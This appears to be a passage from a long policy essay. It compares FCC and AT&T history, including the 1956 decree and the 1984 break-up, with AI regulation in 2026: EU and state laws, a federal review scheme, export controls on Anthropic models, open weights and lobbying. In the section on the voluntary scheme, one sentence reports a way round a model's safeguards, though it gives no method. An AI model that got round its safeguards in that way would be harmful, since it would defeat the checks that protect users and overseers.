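| Limits on cable television in the 100 largest markets, 1966 | Television broadcasters | Free local stations might lose viewers and close | Cable companies and viewers who wanted more channels |

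Interference was a real problem in 1926. A court had ruled that Hoover could not refuse licences or enforce frequencies, and about 200 new stations went on the air within months. The economist Thomas Hazlett argued in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (1990) that licensing was not the only solution, because an Illinois court had already begun to protect a station's frequency as if it were property. Property rights in frequencies would also have favoured established stations, but a newcomer could have bought a frequency from one of them.

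The FM case is harder to judge. The FCC's engineers predicted interference, though Armstrong and others disputed the forecast, and a regulator acting in good faith might have made the same decision. The decision meant that FM needed new transmitters and receivers. FM did not overtake AM among American listeners until the late 1970s, although competition from television also slowed its growth.

The cable rule stopped cable companies in large markets from bringing in distant stations unless they could show at a hearing that this would serve the public. Broadcasters fairly complained that cable companies paid nothing for the programmes they picked up, but requiring them to pay would have solved that without keeping the channels off cable. The FCC loosened the limits in 1972 and had removed most of them by 1980.

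### What the wait for mobile phones cost

In 1947 engineers at Bell Labs, AT&T's research company, proposed dividing a city into small cells so that many callers could use the same frequencies at once. The FCC gave the most suitable frequencies to television instead, and many of those channels stayed empty. In 1970 it set some of the channels aside for mobile telephones. Broadcasters wanted to keep them, while Motorola and small mobile-radio companies objected to a plan that would have reserved the new service for telephone companies. The first commercial cellular service in the United States did not open in Chicago until October 1983.

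A 1991 study for the consulting firm NERA, by Jeffrey Rohlfs, Charles Jackson and Tracey Kelley, put the cost of the delay in cellular service at $86 billion in 1990 dollars. It assumed that the FCC could have issued licences in 1972 and service could have begun in 1973. That is probably too early for a mass market, because microprocessors were new and telephones would have been heavy and expensive. Japan opened its first cellular service in 1979. If that was the earliest practical date, the delay was four years instead of ten, and scaling the estimate in proportion gives about $34 billion.

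Another MIT economist, Jerry Hausman, estimated in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997) that cellular service was worth as much as $50 billion a year to consumers. Such figures measure the difference between what people would have paid and what they did pay. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises,

yearly gain to consumers = yearly spending ÷ (2 × ε)

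Here ε is the percentage by which customers cut their use when the price rises 1 percent. If they spend $20 billion a year, they gain $20 billion when ε is 0.5 and $10 billion when ε is 1. The answer depends heavily on the assumed shape of demand, because nobody observes how much people would buy at prices far above those charged. But even the cautious figures are large, and none of the FCC's reasons for waiting involved a danger that an earlier start would have made irreversible.

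### Free patents, but no customers

By the mid-1950s the Bell System owned or controlled 98 percent of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85 percent of local ones. The Justice Department had sued in 1949 to separate AT&T from Western Electric. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for weapons research, lobbied against the separation. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to license its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications.

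Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, used the decree to test whether Bell's patents had held back other inventors. The decree made 7,820 patents free to use, more than half of them outside telecommunications. A patent must cite the earlier patents it builds on, even if they are free to use, so citations give a rough count of the later inventions that built on a patent. The researchers compared 4,533 Bell patents published before 1949 with about 70,000 others of the same age and technical field that inventors had cited equally often until then.

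Citations to the two groups moved together until 1954. They diverged in 1955, when firms could already expect the settlement, and converged again around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. Other companies cited each Bell patent 0.135 times a year, 17 percent more than the estimated 0.115 times without the decree.

Young firms and individual inventors with few patents accounted for about 70 percent of the gain. Their citations rose 32 percent, compared with 6 percent for everyone else. Before the decree, Bell had charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of sales and given better terms to companies that could offer patents in exchange, which start-ups seldom could.

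The economic historian Richard Langlois, in *Memes and Myths of Antitrust*, objects that the decree only formalised what was already AT&T's policy. But one of the study's checks found no rise in citations by General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT, which already had agreements to share patents with Bell. The decree therefore evidently changed something for firms without such agreements. The size of its effect is less certain, since an earlier draft, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, put the increase in citations at only 7 percent.

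The remedy failed in the industry it was meant to open. Almost all the extra inventions were in other fields, such as measuring instruments and audio equipment. Any manufacturer now had free access to Bell's patents, but the Bell companies that ran most of the country's telephones still bought their equipment from Western Electric, so other manufacturers had almost nobody to sell telephone equipment to.

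The decree also shifted Bell's own research toward telecommunications, because the company could no longer enter other businesses. Bell did not cut its research much overall, probably because regulators let it earn a set return on its investments and it could still charge for new patents. A company that depended on patent income might have responded differently.

### The break-up of 1984

In 1974 the Justice Department sued again, alleging that AT&T used its control of local lines to exclude competing long-distance companies and equipment makers. Under a settlement announced in 1982, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies at the start of 1984. They became seven independent regional companies, which had to connect all long-distance companies on equal terms and could not manufacture equipment. They therefore had little reason to favour Western Electric, whose share of their equipment purchases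 fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986.

*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares patenting in technologies where Bell had been active with patenting in closely related technologies where it had not. Patenting in the two groups had followed similar paths during the 1970s. After the settlement, patents in Bell's fields rose 19 percent relative to the others (margin of error 7 to 31 percent), or about 1,065 extra patents a year. They also covered a wider range of technical approaches.

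Companies that had patented before accounted for 63 percent of the increase, and most of them already worked in the same field. Access to customers in 1984 mainly helped firms that knew how to make the products but had lacked buyers, whereas free patents in 1956 had mainly helped small newcomers.

Many people had feared that the breakup of the Bell System would harm Bell Labs. AT&T and the other successor companies filed about 107 fewer patents a year than a comparison group built from IBM, Kodak and General Electric. That shortfall equals 24 percent of Bell's yearly average from 1970 to 1981. However, they filed more of the patents that later inventors cited most. The data end in 1990, too soon to show whether competition gradually weakened the kind of basic research that had produced the transistor.

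Computers and optical fibre were changing telecommunications in the same years, and the FCC was loosening other rules. Watzinger and Schnitzer test several such explanations and still find an effect from the break-up. But if digital technology helped Bell's fields more than neighbouring ones, part of the effect they attribute to the break-up came from computers.

### Permission and access

A permission rule requires a newcomer to get official approval before it may sell, while an access rule requires the established firm to supply something the newcomer needs. Delay under a permission rule helps the established firm. In the Hush-A-Phone case, AT&T could sell equipment until the FCC stopped it, but its competitors needed FCC approval before they could sell theirs. The D.C. Circuit said this arrangement "seems inherently unfair". Cable and mobile-telephone companies also had to wait for approval.

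Access rules leave the established firm other ways to resist. It still controls what it has to share, so it can charge a high price, require an adaptor or respond slowly. For telephones, such rules worked best when someone other than AT&T set the technical standard and AT&T's own products had to meet it. The rules also have to cover everything a newcomer lacks, whereas the 1956 decree gave equipment makers access to patents and left them without customers.

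The break-up went further by removing the local companies' reason to obstruct AT&T's competitors. But breaking up a company can be very expensive. ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023) notes that competition law therefore often relies on rules of conduct, such as the European Union's Digital Markets Act for large online platforms.

Equipment registration shows that rules that restrict a market can work together with rules that open it. A maker still had to pass a test before selling, a fixed cost that is hardest on small firms. But the examiner did not sell telephones, and passing gave the maker the right to connect to every telephone line in the country.

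Pai doubts that governments can manage competition even this way. A 1996 law made local telephone companies lease parts of their networks to competitors, but by 2013 only a small fraction of households bought service from firms that depended on these leases. Mobile, cable and internet telephone companies had taken far more customers, and no official had planned that. This is a good argument against expecting much from firms that resell an incumbent's service, but a weaker one against requiring companies to connect each other's calls, because few people would have bought a mobile telephone that could not reach a landline.

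### How far one industry's history goes

The telephone industry shows that regulation does not always protect established firms, since government orders opened the equipment market. It also shows that a rule can be harmful even when the official reasons for it are good, as when the FCC cited service quality to defend a ban on a plastic cup.

The AT&T case cannot show how often either outcome occurs. AT&T was unusual in controlling most of a national network that every competitor had to use. In a market where customers can easily switch to a separate product, a duty to share might add little competition and discourage investment. Watzinger and Schnitzer also studied the 1911 break-up of Standard Oil and found that patents in oil-related fields rose about 15 percent. Standard Oil had controlled the transport of oil much as AT&T controlled local lines, so the two cases support each other, but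 only for firms that hold such a bottleneck.

The studies also count patents, and patent counts don't measure whether a new invention made telephone operators or repair workers more valuable. The studies are good evidence that opening a market can produce more inventions, and more varied ones.

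## AI rules and the firms they favour

In late 2026, AI developers are subject to a European law, two American state laws and a federal review scheme whose text the White House has not published. The state laws apply only to companies that train the most powerful models, while part of the European law also applies to small firms that use AI but do not develop it. Leading developers have campaigned for some AI rules and against others.

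### Who has to comply

The European and state laws identify powerful models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. If an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40 percent of its top speed, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million, not counting staff, data and failed experiments.

| Rule | Whom it reaches | Main duties | Largest fine |
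|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers that offer such models in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Document the model and summarise its training data; above the threshold, also test for serious risks and report incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Makers and users of any size, for purposes such as hiring and lending | Manage risks, keep records, provide human oversight | The same, but whichever is lower for small firms |
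| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly sales | Report serious incidents; above the sales threshold, also publish a safety plan | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As amended, developers above the same two thresholds | Publish a safety plan and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
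| US federal framework | Models above a classified level of hacking ability | Offer the government early access | None on paper |

The European Union amended its AI law in July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. It also extended some of the relief for small firms to companies with fewer than 750 employees.

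The postponement also helps firms that already sell high-risk systems. Under the Act, a system on sale before the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The delay gives established sellers of hiring software 16 more months to release products that qualify for this exemption. The advantage may be brief, because AI products change often.

California's sales threshold is much less likely to discourage growth than the French fifty-employee rule. If the extra duties cost $5 million a year, that would be 1 percent of sales for a developer that has just reached $500 million. A fast-growing company has little reason to hold its sales at $499 million to avoid that cost.

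### Few of these rules concern workers

California's law covers catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. This definition does not include job losses, even if a model eliminated a million clerical jobs.

The European law deals more directly with the workplace. Its high-risk uses include AI that helps to hire, promote, dismiss or monitor staff, and employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. These duties protect people from unfair decisions, but they do little to steer AI toward tools that complement workers, and could even discourage such tools. From December 2027, an employer that uses AI to choose among ten applicants for a bookkeeping job will have to meet extra duties, while an employer that uses AI to do the bookkeeping itself will not.

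### How a voluntary scheme came to work like a licence

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told the director of the National Security Agency to use classified tests to decide which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they could choose together with the government. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

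Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and the company had to withdraw both until 1 July. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling concerns about vulnerabilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold and apparently rested on Amazon's report of a way round the model's safeguards.

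OpenAI then agreed to the government's request to limit the 26 June release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, quotes Axios as reporting that the administration gave the "green light" for a broad launch on 8 July. Adam Conner, who wrote the article, made a similar argument in an October 2026 piece for Lawfare, a legal publication. The White House disputes that this is a licensing system, and one of its officials told CNBC that it does not approve private companies' releases. CNBC's report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), nevertheless found that the administration was deciding who could use new models first.

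The legal basis is weak. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that compulsory licensing would need either an existing statute, which the order does not cite, or a new one. Export law is a poor substitute, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explains. The government would have to count the mere possibility of foreigners obtaining a model's answers as an export, but the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that this is not one. The bureau could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it rescinded the rule that would have created a category for them.

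### A secret rulebook

The administration finished the AI review framework on 1 August 2026 and showed it to selected technology companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out. More than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November.

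Secrecy around the AI framework could delay newcomers. Medical device makers won approval much faster once the FDA had published guidance, but a start-up that cannot read the framework lacks such guidance. It may not know whether its model is covered, though the order lets developers ask.

Early access can also favour some customers over others. A bank that gets a new model a month before its rivals can find and fix weaknesses in its systems first. Anthropic and OpenAI had often chosen large corporate customers for early access, so government selection would not necessarily be worse for small firms. The June order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

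However, Anthropic, one of the largest developers, was the first company to lose its products under this system. Good relations with the administration seem to matter at least as much as size. Anthropic had been in a legal dispute with the Defense Department since February, and the Center for American Progress warns that a president could block one company's model while approving a competitor's. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, also expects any such choke point to become a tool of political power. It prefers voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's AI centre, which Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed since 2024.

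A large company can also survive a suspension more easily. Two of Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, but the company had others to sell. A start-up with one model and expenses of $10 million a month would spend about $6 million in that time with no revenue.

### A billion-dollar model and a ten-person agency

For a company that trains a leading model, the cost of complying with AI law is small compared with its other costs. There is no reliable public estimate of what the laws on powerful models cost, but surveys of GDPR costs give a rough guide, with large firms spending up to $70 million. That is 7 percent of a $1 billion training run, and a newcomer that can raise $1 billion can probably raise another $70 million. One economist interviewed for a study of AI lobbying said that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when training runs cost billions.

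This reasoning is weaker at Europe's lower threshold. If a model takes $14 million of computing to train, a compliance cost of even $1.7 million, the amount small and midsize firms reported spending on the GDPR, would add 12 percent. As chips improve, the same amount of computing gets cheaper, so smaller firms will reach the threshold unless regulators raise it.

Most start-ups build products on large models that other companies have trained, or use such products, so Europe's duties for high-risk systems matter more to them than its duties for companies that train large models. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that for an average high-risk system, which costs about €170,000, complying would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and checks another €3,000 to €7,500. Together these would add 5 to 9 percent to the system's cost.

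But a maker also needs a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. In a supporting study for the Commission, Renda and colleagues estimated that a system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. A start-up whose only product cost €170,000 would therefore pay more for the procedures than for the product. A maker of medical devices already has such procedures and would mainly need to adapt them. The Act allows the smallest firms a simplified version, which should reduce the difference.

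A firm that only uses high-risk AI faces lower costs, though they may still be large for its budget. The Commission estimated that human oversight would take €5,000 to €8,000 of staff time a year. Suppose a ten-person recruitment agency pays €6,000 a year for software that sorts applications. Oversight would raise that to between €11,000 and €14,000, and the agency might go back to reading applications by hand. A company with a thousand recruiters would need more oversight, but it could spread the work of writing procedures and training supervisors across all of them.

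These estimates predate the final text of the law, so the true costs may be higher. They still show that the law's effect on entry depends on where in the market a firm operates. The cost of chips and staff keeps far more firms out of developing leading models than the law does. But the law could determine which firms are able to compete in making or using specialised tools, because the paperwork can cost more than the product.

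### Models that anyone can copy

An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so anyone can run and alter the model. Start-ups can use such models to compete without training their own or paying a large developer for access. Europe's law exempts openly licensed models from some documentation duties, unless they exceed the threshold for serious risks. California's law has no such exemption, but few open-weight developers reach both of its thresholds.

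Staged release, which the American government required for GPT-5.6, suits closed models better than open-weight ones. OpenAI could serve a few partners first and the public later, and could withdraw the model if something went wrong. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. A rule requiring developers to be able to recall their models would therefore effectively ban open weights.

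One good reason to restrict open models is that nobody can undo the release if one turns out to be dangerous. But a restriction would also protect the developers of closed models from their cheapest competitors. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects the new Democratic majorities in Congress to look harder at companies that host Chinese open-weight models. If Congress restricted hosting, American start-ups that rely on these models would have to pay more or switch to weaker ones.

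Rules that bind only American companies could also shift business abroad. The consultancy Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releasing American models could slow innovation at home and help Chinese rivals. OpenAI expects models developed around the world, including open ones, to become nearly as capable as today's most advanced models. If so, limits on today's leading companies would delay the spread of dangerous abilities only for a while, giving people time to repair vulnerable systems.

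### What the companies have asked for

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that he would create an agency that licensed AI development above a certain level of capability and could withdraw a licence if a company broke safety standards. Later that month, in *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman and two colleagues wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below a significant threshold without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". Such a licence would have affected start-ups close to catching up with OpenAI, but not most others.

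Meanwhile, OpenAI was asking for lighter rules in Europe. Time reported in June 2023 that it had lobbied officials there not to classify general-purpose systems such as its GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. The two positions both suited OpenAI, and they are compatible, since a company can want strict rules for future models and light ones for the models it sells today.

In Washington, the companies' main request has been a federal law that overrides state laws. A June 2026 draft bill from a Republican and a Democrat in the House would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bill would also have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Labour unions and consumer groups opposed it, and a safety group said it did too little about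 the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

A single national law can help small firms, which struggle to follow 50 different state laws. But California's and New York's laws on powerful models barely affect small firms, so overriding them would mostly relieve large developers. The dispute was still going on at the end of November. The privacy group EPIC, which has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase them (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)).

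By September, AI companies were also asking for an agency that regulates only AI and for immunity from laws against collusion, according to the law professor Zephyr Teachout in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). The immunity would let competitors agree to slow down. OpenAI had already called on the leading developers to agree on shared safety principles.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further by proposing limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would agree on the limits and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a measure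 of how well a model predicts text.

The choice of measure could itself favour some firms. Within days, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expected a limit based on perplexity to push developers toward reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. A company good at reinforcement learning could build a much more capable model than its rivals under the same limit.

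If a limit on capability stops the leading AI companies at a certain level, their competitors can catch up, and prices should fall. The barrier to entry would come instead from the safeguards required to go past that level. If demonstrating those safeguards cost $200 million, only a few companies could go further.

### Objections from right and left

Free-market critics suspect that safety rules protect the companies that ask for them. The R Street Institute applies Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers, though it accepts that many advocates are sincere. It says developers might want protection because five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, another ten are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023.

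The libertarian magazine Reason recalls that Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress in 2018 that a larger company "just has the resources" to follow more rules, while a small one starting out might struggle. His testimony shows that a large company understood how it could gain from regulation. It does not show that the company obtained a rule for that purpose.

R Street would rely on private standards and insurers, and cites credit-rating agencies as private firms whose income depends on their credibility. But before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, rating agencies gave top marks to many mortgage securities that later failed, and the sellers of those securities had paid for the ratings. A private AI tester paid by developers would have the same incentive to be lenient.

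Teachout, who is on the left, objects more to special rules for AI than to strict ones. She argues that lawsuits, consumer protection and criminal law already discourage companies from building dangerous products, because investors avoid firms that may have to pay for large harms. She also thinks a single federal regulator would be easier to capture than 50 state attorneys general and thousands of private plaintiffs. In her view, companies can share safety information without immunity from antitrust law, which would let them form a cartel.

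Her argument for having many enforcers is strong, especially after the events of June. Her confidence in lawsuits is harder to accept for disasters that would cost more than a company is worth, because liability does little to deter a company that cannot pay.

### The case for letting competitors agree

Safety advocates answer that competition is part of the danger. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that no company can slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals.

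An invented example shows why. Two companies share a market worth $20 billion. If both spend six months testing a new model, each earns $10 billion. If only one releases early, it earns $16 billion and leaves $4 billion for the other. Each early release also causes accidents and lost trust that can be expected to cost both companies $4 billion. The first company's result, in billions of dollars, depends on both decisions:

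| | Second company waits | Second company releases early |
|---|---|---|
| First company waits | 10 | 0 |
| First company releases early | 12 | 2 |

Each company earns $2 billion more by releasing early than by waiting, whatever the other does. Both therefore release early and earn $2 billion each, although an agreement to wait would have earned them $10 billion each. The public would also gain from waiting if it bears some of the harm from accidents.

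Antitrust law is an obstacle to AI developers agreeing to hold back a product, because cartels make such agreements too. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement, but a favourable answer does not stop states or private plaintiffs from suing. A narrow exemption could cover agreements on safety tests and release dates, while those on prices, wages and customers would remain subject to ordinary antitrust law. If the terms were public and open to any developer, newcomers could more easily spot an agreement designed to exclude them.

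An agreement between two companies also fails if a third ignores it and takes their customers. The signatories then need a government to bind everyone, and the safety agreement starts to resemble the limits on entry that protected airlines. John Schulman, who signed the July statement, would prefer companies to design the arrangements voluntarily before the government steps in, according to The Decoder. That would be faster, but the firms with the most to gain from the arrangements would write the first draft.

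### Lobbyists and campaign money

OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, according to public disclosures reported by MIT Technology Review. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, though it also lobbies on many other subjects. Even Meta's total is small compared with the cost of training a leading model, so a large developer can justify spending that much for a small chance of a more favourable law.

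Companies have also funded opposing campaigns over AI rules. Leading the Future, a political committee funded largely by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by Greg Brockman and his wife, raised about $125 million in 2025. It supports a single national framework in place of state laws, and it campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic's gift could reflect concern for safety, an attempt to burden competitors, or both.

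Bores accuses OpenAI of saying one thing and lobbying for another. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he points to its efforts to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would require outside audits. OpenAI answers that it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. A voluntary policy is useful, but the company can change it at any time.

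### Two studies of capture

The more careful study of AI companies' influence on policy, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), draws on 17 interviews from early 2024. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts. Most were American, and none then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed each expert a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

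| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by framing rules as a gift to China | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Funding and shaping academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials receive | 9 |
| Technical or social prestige | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed using rules to hinder competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that developers did not yet have profitable products to protect. That point was reasonable in early 2024 but is much weaker now that the leading companies sell to businesses around the world.

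Wei and colleagues also report that most of the experts they interviewed did not think industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence. The experts named 14 goals for AI regulation, which makes capture hard to prove, because anyone who claims capture has to say what the public interest is. The study is good evidence of how informed outsiders saw lobbying at the time, but it cannot show how often the lobbying worked.

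The second study, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture from earlier research and media reports. It then searched for them in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. It found 249 cases. The most common types were narratives that portray regulation as unnecessary or excessive, such as "regulation stifles innovation", and the avoidance or disputed interpretation of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

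These counts measure what journalists wrote about during four unusual periods, when companies were arguing about regulation in public. Quiet efforts to shape a technical standard would rarely appear. The study also counts an argument as a form of capture even though it may be correct. Some rules do hold back innovation, as research on the GDPR and French labour law found, and a company that says so may be informing officials rather than misleading them. Under Carpenter and Moss's proposed standard, a researcher would still need to show that the argument moved policy away from the public interest.

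### Higher barriers, weaker rules or both?

Both studies found more effort to weaken rules than to raise barriers, which fits the view of Carpenter and Moss that this form of capture is now the more common one. The companies' requests are more varied, and several would affect large developers and newcomers differently:

| Request | Effect on leading developers | Effect on newcomers |
|---|---|---|
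| Licences above a capability threshold | More duties, but some protection from new rivals | A barrier for those close to the frontier, none for the rest |
| No compulsory outside audits | Fewer duties | Fewer duties, but no independent proof to show customers |
| A federal override of state laws | Fewer duties | Simpler rules, if the override covers laws that apply to them |
| Relief from antitrust law | Freedom to coordinate | A risk of exclusion |
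| Agreed limits on capability | Slower progress | Time to catch up, unless the required safeguards are expensive |

A company can also pursue weaker rules and higher barriers at the same time. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. They would then have no new compliance costs, while competitors would have to meet the same standard. For example, if Congress replaced state AI laws with a requirement to run the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic run today, the two companies would escape stricter state rules, and a new developer would have to build a testing department. The public might still be better off if the tests caught dangerous models that the new developer would otherwise have released.
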